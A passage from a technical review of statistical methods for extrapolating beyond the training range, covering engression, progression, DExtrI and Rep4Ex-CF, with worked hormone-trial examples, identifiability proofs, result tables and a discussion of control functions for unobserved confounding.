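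For engression with the same uniform noise, the uncertainty at distance δ past the training edge is Lδ²/4, for δ up to 2. At δ = 1, this is a quarter of the uncertainty of ordinary regression. Far from the edge, the advantage over ordinary regression levels off at L·η_max.

*ANGLE* (2026) extends engression to outcomes that are directions, such as wind bearings. Noise on a circle is always bounded, and the uncertainty is again zero only up to some distance past the training range.

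Simulations by Shen and Meinshausen agree with the theory. The simulations used four curves, with training inputs up to 2 and normal noise with a standard deviation of about 1. Over 20 repetitions, engression's estimates of the median had almost no spread up to an input of about 4, or two standard deviations past the edge of the training range. The estimates from ordinary networks spread widely as soon as inputs passed 2. With more noise, engression stayed accurate further out.

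If the noise is really post-additive, engression can still give a definite but wrong answer. Shen and Meinshausen study quadratic curves with data at only two inputs, where engression converges to the straight line through the true curve at those inputs. For the curve x + x² and inputs 1 and 2, that line predicts 18 at x = 5, where the true value is 30. They regard the line as a useful fallback, since infinitely many quadratics fit the data equally well by least squares.

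### Engression on real data

In the air-pollution example, ordinary networks trained on the lowest quarter of the data gave widely varying predictions beyond it. Shen and Meinshausen also trained engression with the same architectures and numbers of runs. Its predictions stayed close to the data for some distance past the training range and then diverged moderately, and they depended little on the number of layers.

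In a larger comparison, Shen and Meinshausen used 30 pairs of variables from fields such as climate science, biology and public health. Predicting each variable from the other gave 59 tasks rather than 60, because one variable served only as an outcome. For each task, they split the data at five quantiles of the input and trained on each side in turn, giving 590 configurations. They chose the neural networks' settings by cross-validation within the training range. The table shows the share of configurations in which each method's squared error outside that range was well above the lowest error of any method.

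| Method | More than 10% above the lowest error | More than twice the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 3% |
| Network trained on absolute error | 44% | 9% |
| Network trained on squared error | 56% | 25% |
| Linear regression | 54% | 11% |
| Linear quantile regression | 61% | 13% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% | 28% |

Engression's error depended less on its settings than the ordinary networks' error did. Its error, averaged over all 18 settings, was more than 10% above the lowest in 35% of configurations, compared with 86% and 83% for the ordinary networks.

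The 590 configurations reuse the same 30 pairs, so they are not independent. Engression did well overall, but this does not show that real data follow the pre-additive model, which can hold in at most one of the two directions unless the relation is linear. Some of engression's success may come from falling back to a nearly straight line, since linear methods often ranked second.

### Progression

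Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, rely on the tails of the data instead of hidden variation in the input. They first put inputs and outcomes on a common scale according to how rare they are. On this scale, which comes from the Laplace distribution, a value that one case in 1,000 exceeds becomes 6.2, and a value that one in 10,000 exceeds becomes 8.5. They then assume that, for large inputs x\*, the median outcome on the new scale approaches

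a·x\* + b·(x\*)^β, with a between −1 and 1 and β between 0 and 1.

If the outcome is an increasing function of the input without noise, then y\* = x\* however curved the function is, because an input that one case in 10,000 exceeds has an outcome that is exceeded equally rarely. With noise, the slope can be lower. When the input and the noise are normal and the true relation is linear, the slope equals the share of the outcome's variance that the input explains. To return to the original units, the method estimates the tails of both variables with generalised Pareto distributions, a standard model for values above a high threshold.

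This assumption covers many post-additive models, for which engression has no guarantee. The noise must not have heavier tails than the signal f(X), and f typically has to behave like a power of the input when the input is large, though f need not always be monotone. Buriticá and Engelke show that many pre-additive models also satisfy the assumption, but they expect engression to work better for those models because it uses their structure.

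The relative error of the median is guaranteed to approach zero as the threshold moves further into the tail, but the absolute error can still be large when the outcome is large. Both variables must also have no upper limit, which excludes a trial with doses between 0 and 1. Progression predicts at inputs that could have occurred in training but are more extreme than any that did, such as a temperature above the highest on record. These inputs are within the training support, so this is interpolation, even though the sample has no data there.

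Buriticá and Engelke tested progression only in simulations, all with post-additive noise. They drew 1,000 inputs from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The largest value in such a sample is typically around 12, and they made predictions as far out as 48. Progression and engression performed similarly on square-root, quadratic and cubic curves. Engression underestimated the steepness of the cubic, and progression overestimated the steepness of the quadratic.

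When two inputs had additive effects, progression had the lowest error under all three changes to the input distribution. Another test used five inputs, two of which interacted, so the additive version of progression was misspecified. In that test, engression performed best when the mean of an input shifted.

### Interactions from one-factor experiments

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, return to noise inside the function and use it to predict new combinations. Their method, DExtrI, trains on experiments that vary one input at a time. Its model is

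Y = Σ f_j(X_j) + Σ g_k(β_k·X + h_k(ε)),

where each f_j is the separate effect of one input, each g_k is an interaction that depends on a weighted sum of inputs, and ε is a single normal noise variable.

Suppose the interaction effect of two drugs is a function g of the sum of their doses and a hidden noise term, and a trial tests each drug alone up to dose 1. A patient on dose 1 of one drug with a noise term of 1 has an interaction effect of g(2), the same as a patient would have on dose 1 of both drugs with a noise term of 0. Hidden variation among single-drug patients can therefore reveal the interaction effect of a combination that no patient in the trial received.

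The assumptions are much more specific than those of engression. The sum of the interaction terms must increase strictly with ε, and the noise terms h_k(ε) must be unbounded. Noise terms that are not proportional to each other must grow at different rates. Each interaction must involve at least two inputs, and no two interactions may involve the same set. The functions g_k must be sums of exponentials multiplied by polynomials, but not plain polynomials. This excludes squares. Šola and colleagues give a counterexample in which models with squared and cubed terms agree on all one-factor data but combine the inputs differently.

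Under these conditions, one-factor data determine the full distribution of outcomes for every combination of inputs within their separate ranges. Outside those ranges, they determine only the interaction part, up to a constant, so the theorem does not give the outcome at dose 3 of a single drug. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and the networks used in practice do not enforce all of its conditions.

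Šola and colleagues tested DExtrI on two collections of cancer-drug experiments, training on single drugs and predicting combinations. The errors below are mean squared errors, with outcomes divided by their standard deviation in the training data. The additive network fits a separate effect for each drug and no interactions.

| Method | O'Neil (38 drugs) | ALMANAC (101 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| DExtrI | 1.05 | 0.82 |
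| Additive network | 1.68 | 0.73 |
| Engression | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary network | 2.52 | 0.81 |
| Linear regression | 1.76 | 0.87 |

DExtrI was clearly best on the O'Neil data, but its error of 1.05 was still slightly larger than the variance of the single-drug outcomes. On ALMANAC, the ordinary network and the additive network both did better than DExtrI, even though the additive network has no interactions.

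In another test, five methods predicted the error rate of a small neural network from five of its training settings, such as learning rate and width. For each of eight tasks, they were trained on 39 results in which at most one setting differed from a baseline. DExtrI had the lowest error on seven tasks, though on one of them the difference from engression was small (1.302 against 1.304). On the eighth, it had the highest error of the five, 3.38 against 1.83 for engression. Šola and colleagues attribute this poor result to an unusually flat relation between the settings and the error rate.

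The DExtrI experiments also used six ordinary datasets, including bicycle rentals, power-plant output and house prices, with training limited to cases in which at most one input was far from its usual value. DExtrI had the lowest average error in all 18 comparisons, but its error depended heavily on the amount of training data. For the power plant, the error was 0.52 with 25% of the cases used for training and 5.05 with 10%.

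In simulations with 40 inputs, DExtrI's error was far lower than an ordinary network's, but only 1% to 23% lower than the additive network's. Most of that advantage over the ordinary network came from modelling each input's effect separately, which does not require hidden variation.

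## Learning the hidden variables well enough to extrapolate

If the clinic cannot measure the hormone level, it must compute a substitute from the panel of blood readings. The substitute need not equal the level, but a straight line that fits the substitute at ordinary doses must still fit it at dose 3.

### Why units don't matter and curvature does

An encoder φ achieves affine identifiability if there are an invertible matrix H and a vector c such that

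φ(g0(z)) = H·z + c, for every z.

With one hidden variable, this means the encoder returns the level in different units, possibly with the sign reversed. With several, it may also return mixtures of them, as long as the mixing can be undone.

Suppose the encoder returns 10 − 3Z. In the trial Z = 2A + V, so the output is 10 − 6A − 3V, which is still a straight line in the dose plus variation with the same distribution at every dose. Regressing the output on the dose gives slope −6, intercept 10 and residuals −3V. At dose 3 the line gives −8, so the outputs there would be −8 − 3V. Regressing the score on the output ω gives the function ((10 − ω)/3)². Its average over −8 − 3V is the average of (6 + V)², which is 37, the correct answer. The change of units cancels in the same way for any H and c.

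Suppose the encoder returns Z³, as in the earlier example, and V is standard normal. The average output at dose a is then 8a³ + 6a. The best line through it for doses between 0 and 1 is 13.2a − 1.6, which gives 38 at dose 3, while the true average there is 234. The clinic could still learn perfectly that the score is the cube root of ω², where ω is the output. But it would apply this function to outputs around 38 and predict an average score of about 11. A straight line fitted directly to the doses did no worse, predicting 12.

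The residuals are wrong too, because the cube stretches high levels more than low ones, making the outputs vary more at dose 3 than at any dose in the trial. Fitting a curve instead of a line does not help, because many curves agree between 0 and 1 and the clinic would again have to choose among them.

This rules out using some earlier results. One well-known framework in nonlinear independent component analysis, a family of methods for recovering hidden sources from mixtures, recovers each source only up to an unknown, possibly nonlinear function. Saengkyongam and colleagues point out that this is not enough for predicting unseen interventions. That framework also requires the hidden variables to be independent of each other at any given action, whereas Saengkyongam and colleagues let the components of V depend on each other in any way.

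### Linear invariance and the identification theorem

The clinic needs a way to tell 10 − 3Z from Z³ without seeing Z. The model provides one, because the average level at each dose lies on a straight line. The clinic can require the same of the encoder's output. Let W and α be the slope and intercept of the best linear fit of φ(X) on A. The encoder is linearly invariant if

E[φ(X) − (W·A + α) | A = a] = 0, for every a in the support of A.

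An encoder that returns the same number for every patient also meets this requirement, with a slope of zero. A second constraint excludes such an encoder by requiring a one-to-one map from the readings that can occur onto the space of hidden variables.

Theorem 6 of Saengkyongam and colleagues shows that these two constraints are enough. It assumes their model, with an exogenous action, a linear effect on Z and no noise in X, and adds the following conditions:

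- The mixing function g0 is injective (one-to-one), differentiable and Lipschitz.
- V can take any value. Its density is analytic, which means that a convergent power series gives the density near every point. Its characteristic function, E[exp(iω·V)], is never zero.
- The support of A contains an open set. For a single action, this means an interval.
- M0 has full row rank, so the actions can move the hidden variables in every direction.

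Among differentiable, Lipschitz encoders, the ones that satisfy both constraints are then exactly those that recover the hidden variables up to an affine map. Normal distributions satisfy the conditions on V, but mixtures of them may not. For example, an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means −1 and 1 has a characteristic function that is zero at ω = π/2.

Some of these conditions look technical, but simple examples show what goes wrong without them. Take M0 = 1 in each.

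If V is the sum of a standard normal variable and a uniform variable on [−1, 1], its characteristic function is zero at ω = π. The encoder Z + 0.2·sin(πZ) is then linearly invariant but not affine. The uniform variable spans one full period of the sine term, so that term averages to zero at every action.

If V is normal but the trial uses only the doses 0, ½ and 1, the encoder Z + 0.1·sin(2πZ) passes. At dose a, its average output differs from a straight line by a multiple of sin(2πa), which is zero at all three doses. The theorem therefore does not cover trials with a few fixed dose levels, which are common.

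If the actions cannot change one of the hidden variables, the encoder can distort that variable arbitrarily, because the average of its output for that variable will be the same for every action.

The theorem describes the encoders that satisfy the constraints but does not guarantee that one exists. If both g0 and φ are Lipschitz and φ recovers Z up to an affine map, two different levels can never give almost the same readings. A panel on which every reading levels off at high hormone levels violates this. The true inverse of such a panel is too steep to be Lipschitz, so no encoder in the class can recover the level.

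### How the proof works

Let h = φ∘g0, the function that takes the hidden variables to the encoder's output. The aim is to show that h is affine.

Because A is exogenous, V has the same distribution at every action, and linear invariance becomes

E[h(M0·a + V)] = W·a + α, for every a in the support.

The first step is to differentiate both sides with respect to a. The Lipschitz conditions bound the slopes, which justifies moving the derivative inside the average. The result is E[h′(M0·a + V)·M0] = W. Define g(z) = h′(z)·M0 − W, the amount by which the slope of h at z, measured along the actions, differs from the fitted slope. Then

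E[g(t + V)] = 0, for every t = M0·a with a in the support.

So far this says only that the slope errors average to zero around each familiar level.

The second step extends the equation beyond the training range. Since the density of V is analytic, the left side is an analytic function of t. An analytic function that is zero on an open set is zero everywhere. The support of A contains an open set, and M0 maps that set onto an open set of values of t. The average slope error is therefore zero for every t, including values that no action in the data produces.

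The third step removes the averaging. The left side is a convolution, a weighted average of g whose weights are the density of V centred at t. Positive and negative slope errors might cancel in every such average, as they did for the wave with period 2. Wiener's Tauberian theorem rules this out if the characteristic function of V has no zeros, because combinations of shifted copies of the density can then approximate any integrable weighting function. The average of g is therefore zero under every such weighting, so g is zero.

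The slope of h is then constant along the actions, and because M0 has full row rank, it is constant in every direction. So h is affine, and since it is also one-to-one, the matrix H is invertible.

### Why an exact identity may give little help with finite data

The second and third steps rely on exact equality, but with finite data, the clinic knows only that the averages are close to a line.

Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves how much difference this makes to the second step. Exact values on an interval determine an analytic function wherever it extends, but values with any error, however small, put no bound on it elsewhere. If the function is known to stay within limits over some region of the complex plane, a bound becomes possible, but it may be weak. For a function bounded in a strip of half-width 1 and known along the end of the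 strip, the number of reliable digits falls by a factor of 10 with every 1.47 units of distance. Getting 3 digits at a distance of 2π would require starting with 45,000.

Other regions are kinder. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, study a bounded analytic function whose values are known on a grid from −1 to 1, with errors of at most ε. If the grid is fine enough, the best achievable error at a point x > 1 is roughly proportional to ε^α(x), with

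α(x) = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1)) / log ρ.

Here ρ measures how far the function extends into the complex plane. The exponent is 1 at the edge of the data and falls to 0 a finite distance beyond it. For the function 1/(1 + x²), ρ is about 2.41 and the exponent reaches 0 at x = 1.41. At x = 1.2 it is 0.29, so measurements 1,000 times more accurate reduce the extrapolation error by less than a factor of 8. Demanet and Townsend prove that no other procedure, linear or nonlinear, can do substantially better in general. Independent random errors are less harmful than fixed ones because they average out as the number of samples grows.

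The same difficulty occurs in other fields. *Analysis of the Ill-Conditioning of the Discrete Inverse Laplace transform* (2026) describes it in simulations of quantum systems, where exact data determine a unique continuation but small errors in the data can grow dramatically. Linear invariance is a conditional moment restriction, an equation that sets an average to zero at every value of some variable. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that such equations are ill-posed because the unknown function is inside the average.

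The encoder that returns Z³ illustrates this, although it lies outside the theorem's class of encoders because Z³ is not Lipschitz. If M0 = 1 and V is standard normal, the average output at action a is a³ + 3a. The table compares this average with the best straight line when A is uniform on three different ranges.

| | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.7 to 0.7 | −1.2 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the best line | 3.02 | 3.29 | 3.86 |
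| Largest gap between average and line | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Root-mean-square gap | 0.0012 | 0.052 | 0.26 |
| Observations needed to detect the gap | about 97 million | about 83,000 | about 6,400 |
| Line's value at a = 3 (true average: 36) | 9.1 | 9.9 | 11.6 |

The fourth row gives the sample size at which an analyst who already knew to look for a cubic term would typically find the gap to be three standard errors from zero. The encoder's output has a standard deviation of about 4 near a = 0, so a gap of 0.0012 is far smaller than the noise. With 10,000 observations, the curve is clearly visible on the widest range. On the other two ranges, an analyst with that many observations would probably see nothing wrong, and would be badly mistaken about a = 3.

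The third step of the proof has its own weakness, which a wider range of actions does not fix. The encoder Z + 0.2·sin(4Z) is one-to-one, differentiable and Lipschitz. With the same normal V, its average output at action a is a + 0.2·e⁻⁸·sin(4a), which is always within 0.0001 of a straight line. The theorem applies because the characteristic function of V is not zero at ω = 4, but its value there is only 0.0003, so no realistic sample would reveal the wave. The encoder's output still stays within 0.2 of the true level, even far outside the training range. Slow bends that look straight over the training range and keep growing beyond it are more dangerous, but a wider range of actions does reveal them.

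### The Rep4Ex-CF algorithm

The method of Saengkyongam and colleagues turns the two constraints into a loss function for an autoencoder, then uses the encoder in two regressions.

1. Train an encoder φ and a decoder η by minimising E‖X − η(φ(X))‖² + λ·Q(φ), where Q measures departures from linear invariance.
2. Regress φ(X) on A. This gives the slope W, the intercept α and a residual v_i for each observation, which estimates V up to units.
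3. Regress Y on a sum of two functions, ν(φ(X)) + ψ(v). The second corrects for unobserved confounding.
4. For a new action a\*, place every residual around the line's value at a\*, apply ν and average.

The first part of the loss encourages the one-to-one constraint, since a decoder can reconstruct the readings only if the encoder maps different readings to different outputs. The encoder outputs one number per hidden variable, so the analyst has to know or guess how many hidden variables there are.

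The penalty Q uses the residuals r = φ(X) − (W·A + α). Linear invariance says that they average to zero at every action, which is the same as saying that they are uncorrelated with every function of the action. Checking all functions one by one is impossible, but a kernel allows a shortcut. Let k(A, A′) measure the similarity of two actions, and let r′ be the residual of a second, independent observation. Then

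Q(φ) = E[rᵀ·k(A, A′)·r′].

If the encoder's average output lies above the line near some dose, patients with similar doses tend to have positive residuals, so the products of their residuals are positive on average. Where the average lies on the line, positive and negative products cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, Q is zero exactly when the encoder is linearly invariant. Saengkyongam and colleagues set the kernel's width by a standard rule, the median distance between actions.

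The penalty Q grows with the square of the departure from the line. For the encoder that returns Z³, it is therefore about 47,000 times smaller when the actions run from −0.2 to 0.2 than when they run from −1.2 to 1.2, so training on the narrow range barely favors the level over its cube.

The penalty also depends on the scale of the encoder's output. If the encoder divides its output by 10 and the decoder multiplies it by 10, the reconstruction is unchanged but Q falls by a factor of 100. Training can therefore lower the penalty without making the relation straighter. The published scatter plots are consistent with this, since the penalised encoder's outputs span less than one unit, while an ordinary autoencoder's span 20 to 30. Shrinking the output is harmless in itself because the units cancel, but a small Q is evidence of linearity only if it is small relative to the output's variance.

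The weight λ balances the two parts of the loss. If it is too small, the encoder can distort the hidden variables nonlinearly, and if it is too large, reconstruction suffers. Saengkyongam and colleagues train the autoencoder with no penalty and with several values of λ, then choose the largest λ that raises the reconstruction error by less than 20% compared with no penalty. In the case they plot, this rule picks λ = 100, which also recovers the true hidden variables best. To save time, they ran the search only in the first repetition of each setting. As an alternative, they propose the smallest λ at which a statistical test no longer rejects linear invariance. They also suggest holding out part of the range of actions to check the method as a whole.

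For the last step, the full formula is

ŷ(a\*) = average of ν(W·a\* + α + v_i) − average of (ν(φ(x_i)) − y_i).

The second average is needed because the regression cannot tell ν + 5 and ψ − 5 apart. Since U has mean zero, the average of the true outcome function over the training data must equal the average outcome, and this fixes the constant. (The published pseudocode has sums in place of the averages, so anyone implementing it should divide by the number of observations.)

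A second theorem guarantees that the formula is correct for every action, given unlimited data and an encoder that recovers the hidden variables up to an affine map. The theorem also requires the outcome function and the confounding term to be differentiable, and the interior of the support of A to be convex. A trial with doses only from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 1 would fail the convexity condition.

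### Does the encoder recover the hidden variables?

In their first simulations, Saengkyongam and colleagues tested the encoder alone. They drew actions uniformly between −1 and 1 and set Z = s·M0·A + V, where V is normally distributed and s controls the strength of the action. A neural network with random weights turned two or four hidden variables into ten features. They used as many actions as hidden variables, 1,000 observations per data set and 20 repetitions.

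Each encoder's score was the R² from regressing the true Z on its output. An encoder that is correct up to an affine map scores 1. The penalised autoencoder's score rose with the strength of the action and approached 1. An ordinary autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over the hidden variables, scored significantly lower. All three methods used the same data, so the difference supports the claim that reconstruction alone does not identify Z.

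Strength s has the effect that the Z³ example would suggest. Doubling it moves the hidden variables exactly as far as doubling the range of the actions, and either change makes nonlinearity in the encoder easier to detect.

However, a high R² on the training data is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it appears. If Z is standard normal and an encoder returns Z + 0.1·Z³, a linear fit of its output on Z has an R² of 0.97. At Z = 6, the encoder returns 27.6, but the fitted line gives 7.8. Few training observations lie where the two diverge, so the divergence barely affects R², and extrapolation needs a separate test.

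### Does the full method predict unseen actions?

The second set of simulations has one action, one hidden variable and two features, with 10,000 observations and 10 repetitions. The outcome function is −2z + 10·sin(z), a wave around a falling line. Saengkyongam and colleagues drew actions uniformly between −γ and γ, for γ = 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2, and compared predictions beyond that range with the true curve.

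An ordinary neural network that predicted the outcome from the action failed outside the training range in all three cases. Rep4Ex-CF followed the true curve there, more closely as γ increased, and its extrapolation was nearly perfect at γ = 1.2. In further runs at that value, it was also robust to confounding of various strengths and to moderate noise in the features.

The improvement with γ has at least two possible causes, which these experiments vary together. A wider range exposes bends in the encoder, as in the table above. It also produces more observations at extreme levels, which the outcome regression needs even if the encoder is perfect. One could separate the two by increasing the spread of V while narrowing the range of actions, so that the range of levels stays fixed.

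The third set had 2, 4 or 10 actions, the same number of hidden variables, and ten features. The outcome function was a small network of tanh units with random weights. Training actions came from the cube [−1, 1]^d, where d is the number of actions. The 100 test actions came from [−3, −1]^d, so all d actions were outside their training range at once. An oracle version of the method used the true hidden variables and learned only the regressions.

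Over 10 repetitions, Rep4Ex-CF had a much lower mean squared error than the ordinary network for every d, and an error comparable to the oracle's. The oracle was given the hidden variables, so Rep4Ex-CF lost little accuracy by learning them from the features.

The predictions may still have been inaccurate, because the oracle also has to estimate the outcome function from little data. With ten actions, all of them are negative in only about 10 of the 10,000 training observations (one in 1,024), compared with about 2,500 with two actions. Few of the observations with ten actions can therefore resemble those in the test region, so the outcome regression must also extrapolate, and its default behaviour again affects the predictions.

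### Design choices that favour the method

The simulations follow the assumed model closely. The actions are random and act linearly, V is normal, and the main experiments add no noise to the features. This is reasonable for confirming a theorem, but it rules out misspecification, so the simulations test only whether training finds a good encoder from a finite sample.

The analyst also knows things that would be uncertain in practice. The encoder has the correct number of outputs, and there are as many actions as hidden variables. The encoder, the decoder and the true mixing function are all networks with three hidden layers of leaky ReLU units (a variant of ReLU that lets a fraction of negative inputs through), so the encoder's family of functions suits the problem. The encoder and decoder have 32 units per layer, and the mixing function has 16.

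The ordinary network is a weak baseline because it uses only the actions and outcomes, while Rep4Ex-CF also uses the features. As the earlier example of two models that agree between 0 and 1 showed, no method restricted to average outcomes at each action could succeed in general. A stronger baseline would feed an ordinary autoencoder's output into the same regressions. The reported outcome predictions do not include this baseline, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from the linear invariance penalty. The evidence for the penalty itself is the R² from the first set of simulations.

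The tanh outcome function probably widens the gap too. It is bounded, so a ReLU network that continues in a straight line will eventually overshoot it by any amount.

The theorem requires the mixing function and the encoder to be differentiable everywhere, but neither is, because leaky ReLU units have kinks. It also requires the mixing function to be one-to-one, which random weights do not guarantee, particularly when ten hidden variables produce only ten features. The good results suggest that small violations of these conditions do not matter much.

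### Later methods that use more than the average

Linear invariance constrains only the average output at each action, but the model also implies that the encoder's residuals should have the same distribution at every action, because V does. For the encoder that returns Z³, with M0 = 1 and V standard normal, the variance of the output instead rises from 15 at a = 0 to 16.5 at a = 0.2 and 85 at a = 1.2. When actions run only from −0.2 to 0.2, detecting this change in variance still takes about 500,000 observations, though detecting the bend in the average takes nearly 200 times as many.

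*Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* builds this stronger requirement into a method called IRAE. In its model, the action again affects the hidden variables linearly, but the features may also contain a part that the action does not affect. For example, an action might change the colour of an object in a photograph but not its shape. If the residuals are independent of the action, rather than just averaging to zero, its theorem shows that IRAE recovers the hidden variables the action affects, up to an invertible linear map.

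The theorem replaces the conditions on V's density with bounded completeness, a standard assumption in work on instrumental variables. Bounded completeness means that no bounded function of the hidden variables, other than zero, averages to zero at every action. The conditions of Saengkyongam and colleagues are closely related to known sufficient conditions for bounded completeness. The theorem also requires the unaffected part of the features to be independent of both the action and V.

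The experiments measure how much a chosen change to the hidden variables raises the outcome, rather than how well each method predicts at unseen actions. After learning an encoder, each method estimated the direction of change that would raise the outcome most, and that change was then applied. The table shows the average rise over 30 repetitions with 10,000 observations each, a quadratic mixing function and a linear outcome. In case 1 the hidden sources of variation are independent. In case 2 the components of V are correlated, and in case 3 the components of the unaffected part are correlated as well.

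| Method | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Linear method that uses the actions | 3.51 | 3.47 | 3.57 |
| Autoencoder whose output the action must predict linearly | 6.11 | 2.29 | 4.90 |
| The same, with residuals independent of the action | 6.42 | 4.62 | 5.80 |
| Full IRAE | 5.77 | 6.53 | 4.91 |

The four methods in the table that use the actions all had much higher averages than the ordinary autoencoder. But using the actions is not enough by itself, since an identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE), which takes them as an extra input to its encoder and decoder, averaged only 0.27, 0.12 and 0.17 in the three cases. Requiring independent residuals raised the average in all three cases, but results varied widely between repetitions, with standard deviations between 5 and 7 both with and without this requirement. Even the largest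 difference, in case 2, could be due to chance. The comparison does not include Rep4Ex-CF or test actions outside the training range.

*Representation Learning for Distributional Perturbation Extrapolation*, an earlier version of the gene-perturbation study by von Kügelgen and colleagues, also proves that the hidden variables can be recovered up to an affine map when each perturbation shifts their average. It uses this result to predict whole distributions of measurements instead of a single outcome.

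Yi and colleagues give a general criterion for when two models that agree at observed actions also agree at unseen ones. They define the attribute potential of an action as the logarithm of the ratio of the hidden variables' density at that action to their density at a reference action. If two models produce the same features at the observed actions, a one-to-one map connects their hidden variables and carries one model's potentials at those actions to the other's. The models also agree at an unseen action exactly when this map carries one model's potential at that action to the other's.

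In the hormone model with a standard normal V, the potential between doses a and 0 is M0·a·z − (M0·a)²/2, which is linear in the level z. A map that carries one linear function to another must be affine, so two doses are enough to exclude Z³, whereas linear invariance needs an interval. The same equation then holds at every other dose, which determines the distribution of the readings at dose 3. This argument requires the analyst to know the shape of V. If V is skewed, an encoder trained to make it look normal will tend to distort the level nonlinearly, and a line fitted to the encoder's output will be inaccurate outside the range.

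## Unobserved confounding between hidden variables and outcome

The undiagnosed illness in the hormone trial makes V and U dependent, even though a lottery assigns the doses. Whether this biases a prediction depends on what we regress the score on.

A regression of the score on the dose is unbiased inside the support, because A is independent of U, but it has no answer at dose 3. To get one we go through the hormone level, and a regression of the score on the level gives

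E[Y | Z = z] = l(z) + E[U | Z = z].

Patients with high levels tend to have a high V, and patients with a high V are more often ill, so the last term is not zero. The step that makes extrapolation possible therefore also introduces confounding.

### The size of the bias

Let M0 be 1, let A be uniform between −1.2 and 1.2, and let U and V be normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ = 0.9. The variance of A is 2.4²/12 = 0.48, so the variance of Z is 1.48, and the covariance of U and Z is 0.9. If l is a straight line, a linear regression of Y on Z overestimates the slope of l by 0.9/1.48 = 0.61. Setting A to 3 moves the average of Z to 3, so the prediction at that value is too high by 1.8.

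A more flexible regression does slightly worse. With unlimited data it recovers E[Y | Z] exactly, but the average of E[U | Z] over the levels of Z that occur at a\* = 3 is 2.0. Levels far above 1.2 can arise only from a large V, so the bias grows by almost 0.9 per unit of Z in that range.

Cross-validation would not detect the mistake. On the training distribution, the biased line has a mean squared error of 0.45, while the true l has an error of 1, because a high level helps to predict illness. At a\* = 3, the biased line's error is 3.6 and the true l's error is still 1.

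### The control variable

The remedy is to include V in the regression. Among patients with the same V, levels differ only because doses differ, and the lottery made the doses independent of the illness. So once we know V, the level tells us nothing more about U:

E[Y | Z, V] = l(Z) + E[U | Z, V] = l(Z) + E[U | V].

In the example, E[U | V] is 0.9·V. Two patients with V = 1 and doses of −1 and 1 have levels of 0 and 2 but the same expected U. The difference between their scores therefore estimates l(2) − l(0) without bias.

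V is called the control variable, and E[U | V], written λ(V) below, is the control function (the "CF" in Rep4Ex-CF). The idea comes from econometrics. Newey, Powell and Vella (1999), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models*, estimate V as the residual of one regression and use it as an input to another. Economists call an exogenous variable that plays the role of the dose an instrument. More recently, *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) uses an instrument to learn a representation of the unmeasured confounder itself, instead of relying on a residual.

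For the average outcome at a new dose, λ(V) drops out because it averages to zero over all patients. It matters when we already have a patient's readings. Saengkyongam and colleagues show that

E[Y | Z = z, do(A = a\*)] = l(z) + λ(z − M0·a\*).

In the hormone trial, where M0 is 2, a level of 6 at dose 3 means V is 0. The same level at dose 1 means V is 4, so the patient is probably ill. If λ(v) = 0.9v, the expected score is 3.6 points higher in the second case.

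These formulas also hold when an encoder's output replaces Z, provided the encoder recovers Z up to an affine map. If the features are noisy, the residual is no longer V alone, and the correction is imperfect.

### Separating the two terms

The regression on Z and V estimates the sum l(Z) + λ(V), but predicting at dose 3 requires l by itself. Suppose that l + h and λ + g fit the data as well as l and λ do. Then h(M0·A + V) + g(V) = 0 for every patient. Among patients with the same V, g(V) is fixed, so h must be constant over all the levels that the trial's doses can give them. Patients with V = 0 have levels from 0 to 2, and patients with V = 1 have levels from 1 to 3. These ranges overlap, so h has the same value on both. Repeating this step for the other values of V shows that h is constant everywhere, and the assumption that U averages zero fixes that constant at zero.

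Han (2011), in *Nonparametric Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models with Weak Instruments*, restates the conditions of Newey and colleagues. The functions must be differentiable, the boundary of the support of A and V must have probability zero, and the actions must be able to move every hidden variable. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, prove a version that also requires the interior of the support to be convex. Saengkyongam and colleagues believe the original argument needs this condition too.

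A simple case supports them. Suppose V lies between −1 and 1 in healthy patients and between 9 and 11 in ill ones, and levels run from −1 to 3 in the healthy group and from 9 to 13 in the ill group. If ill patients score 5 points higher than expected, the difference could come from the illness or from the higher level, and comparing patients within either group cannot show which. At dose 5, healthy patients would have levels between 9 and 11, and their predicted scores under the two explanations differ by 5 points. All the conditions that Han restates hold here, but the support has a gap.

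Convexity is sufficient but not always necessary. If V can take any value, a trial with doses from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 1 still works, because patients with slightly different values of V have overlapping ranges of levels.

A trial that uses only doses 0 and 1 cannot separate l from λ. The higher dose raises every level by 2, so we can add sin(πz) to l and subtract sin(πv) from λ without changing the fit. Gnecco and colleagues show that a few fixed doses are enough if λ is linear and the doses produce overlapping distributions of levels and differ in enough directions. *Identification of treatment effects under limited exogenous variation* (2025) reaches a similar result for average treatment effects. Even an instrument with two values can suffice if the analyst knows the form of the control term. If the analyst instead knows the form of the treatment's effect, the instrument needs at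 least as many values as there are coefficients.

All of this depends heavily on additivity. *Identification in Triangular Systems* notes that a more general model requires V to take every possible value at each value of the regressor. The hormone trial falls far short of this requirement, because at a level of 6, V must lie between 4 and 6.

### Weak actions

Even when the data determine l, the estimate of it may be poor. If the action hardly moves the hidden variables, Z is almost the same as V, and their effects are hard to separate in a regression. Han proves that this near-duplication increases both the bias and the variance of flexible estimates, whereas in linear regression it increases only the variance. The usual rule of thumb for a strong enough instrument, a first-stage F statistic above 10, comes from linear models and can mislead here. Han recommends penalising large coefficients,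 which in simulations reduced the variance considerably and sometimes also the bias.

In the example with ρ = 0.9, the standard error of the slope on Z is inversely proportional to the range of the actions, so it is six times larger for actions between −0.2 and 0.2 than for actions between −1.2 and 1.2. This may be another reason Rep4Ex-CF extrapolated better when Saengkyongam and colleagues widened the range.

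### Boosted control functions
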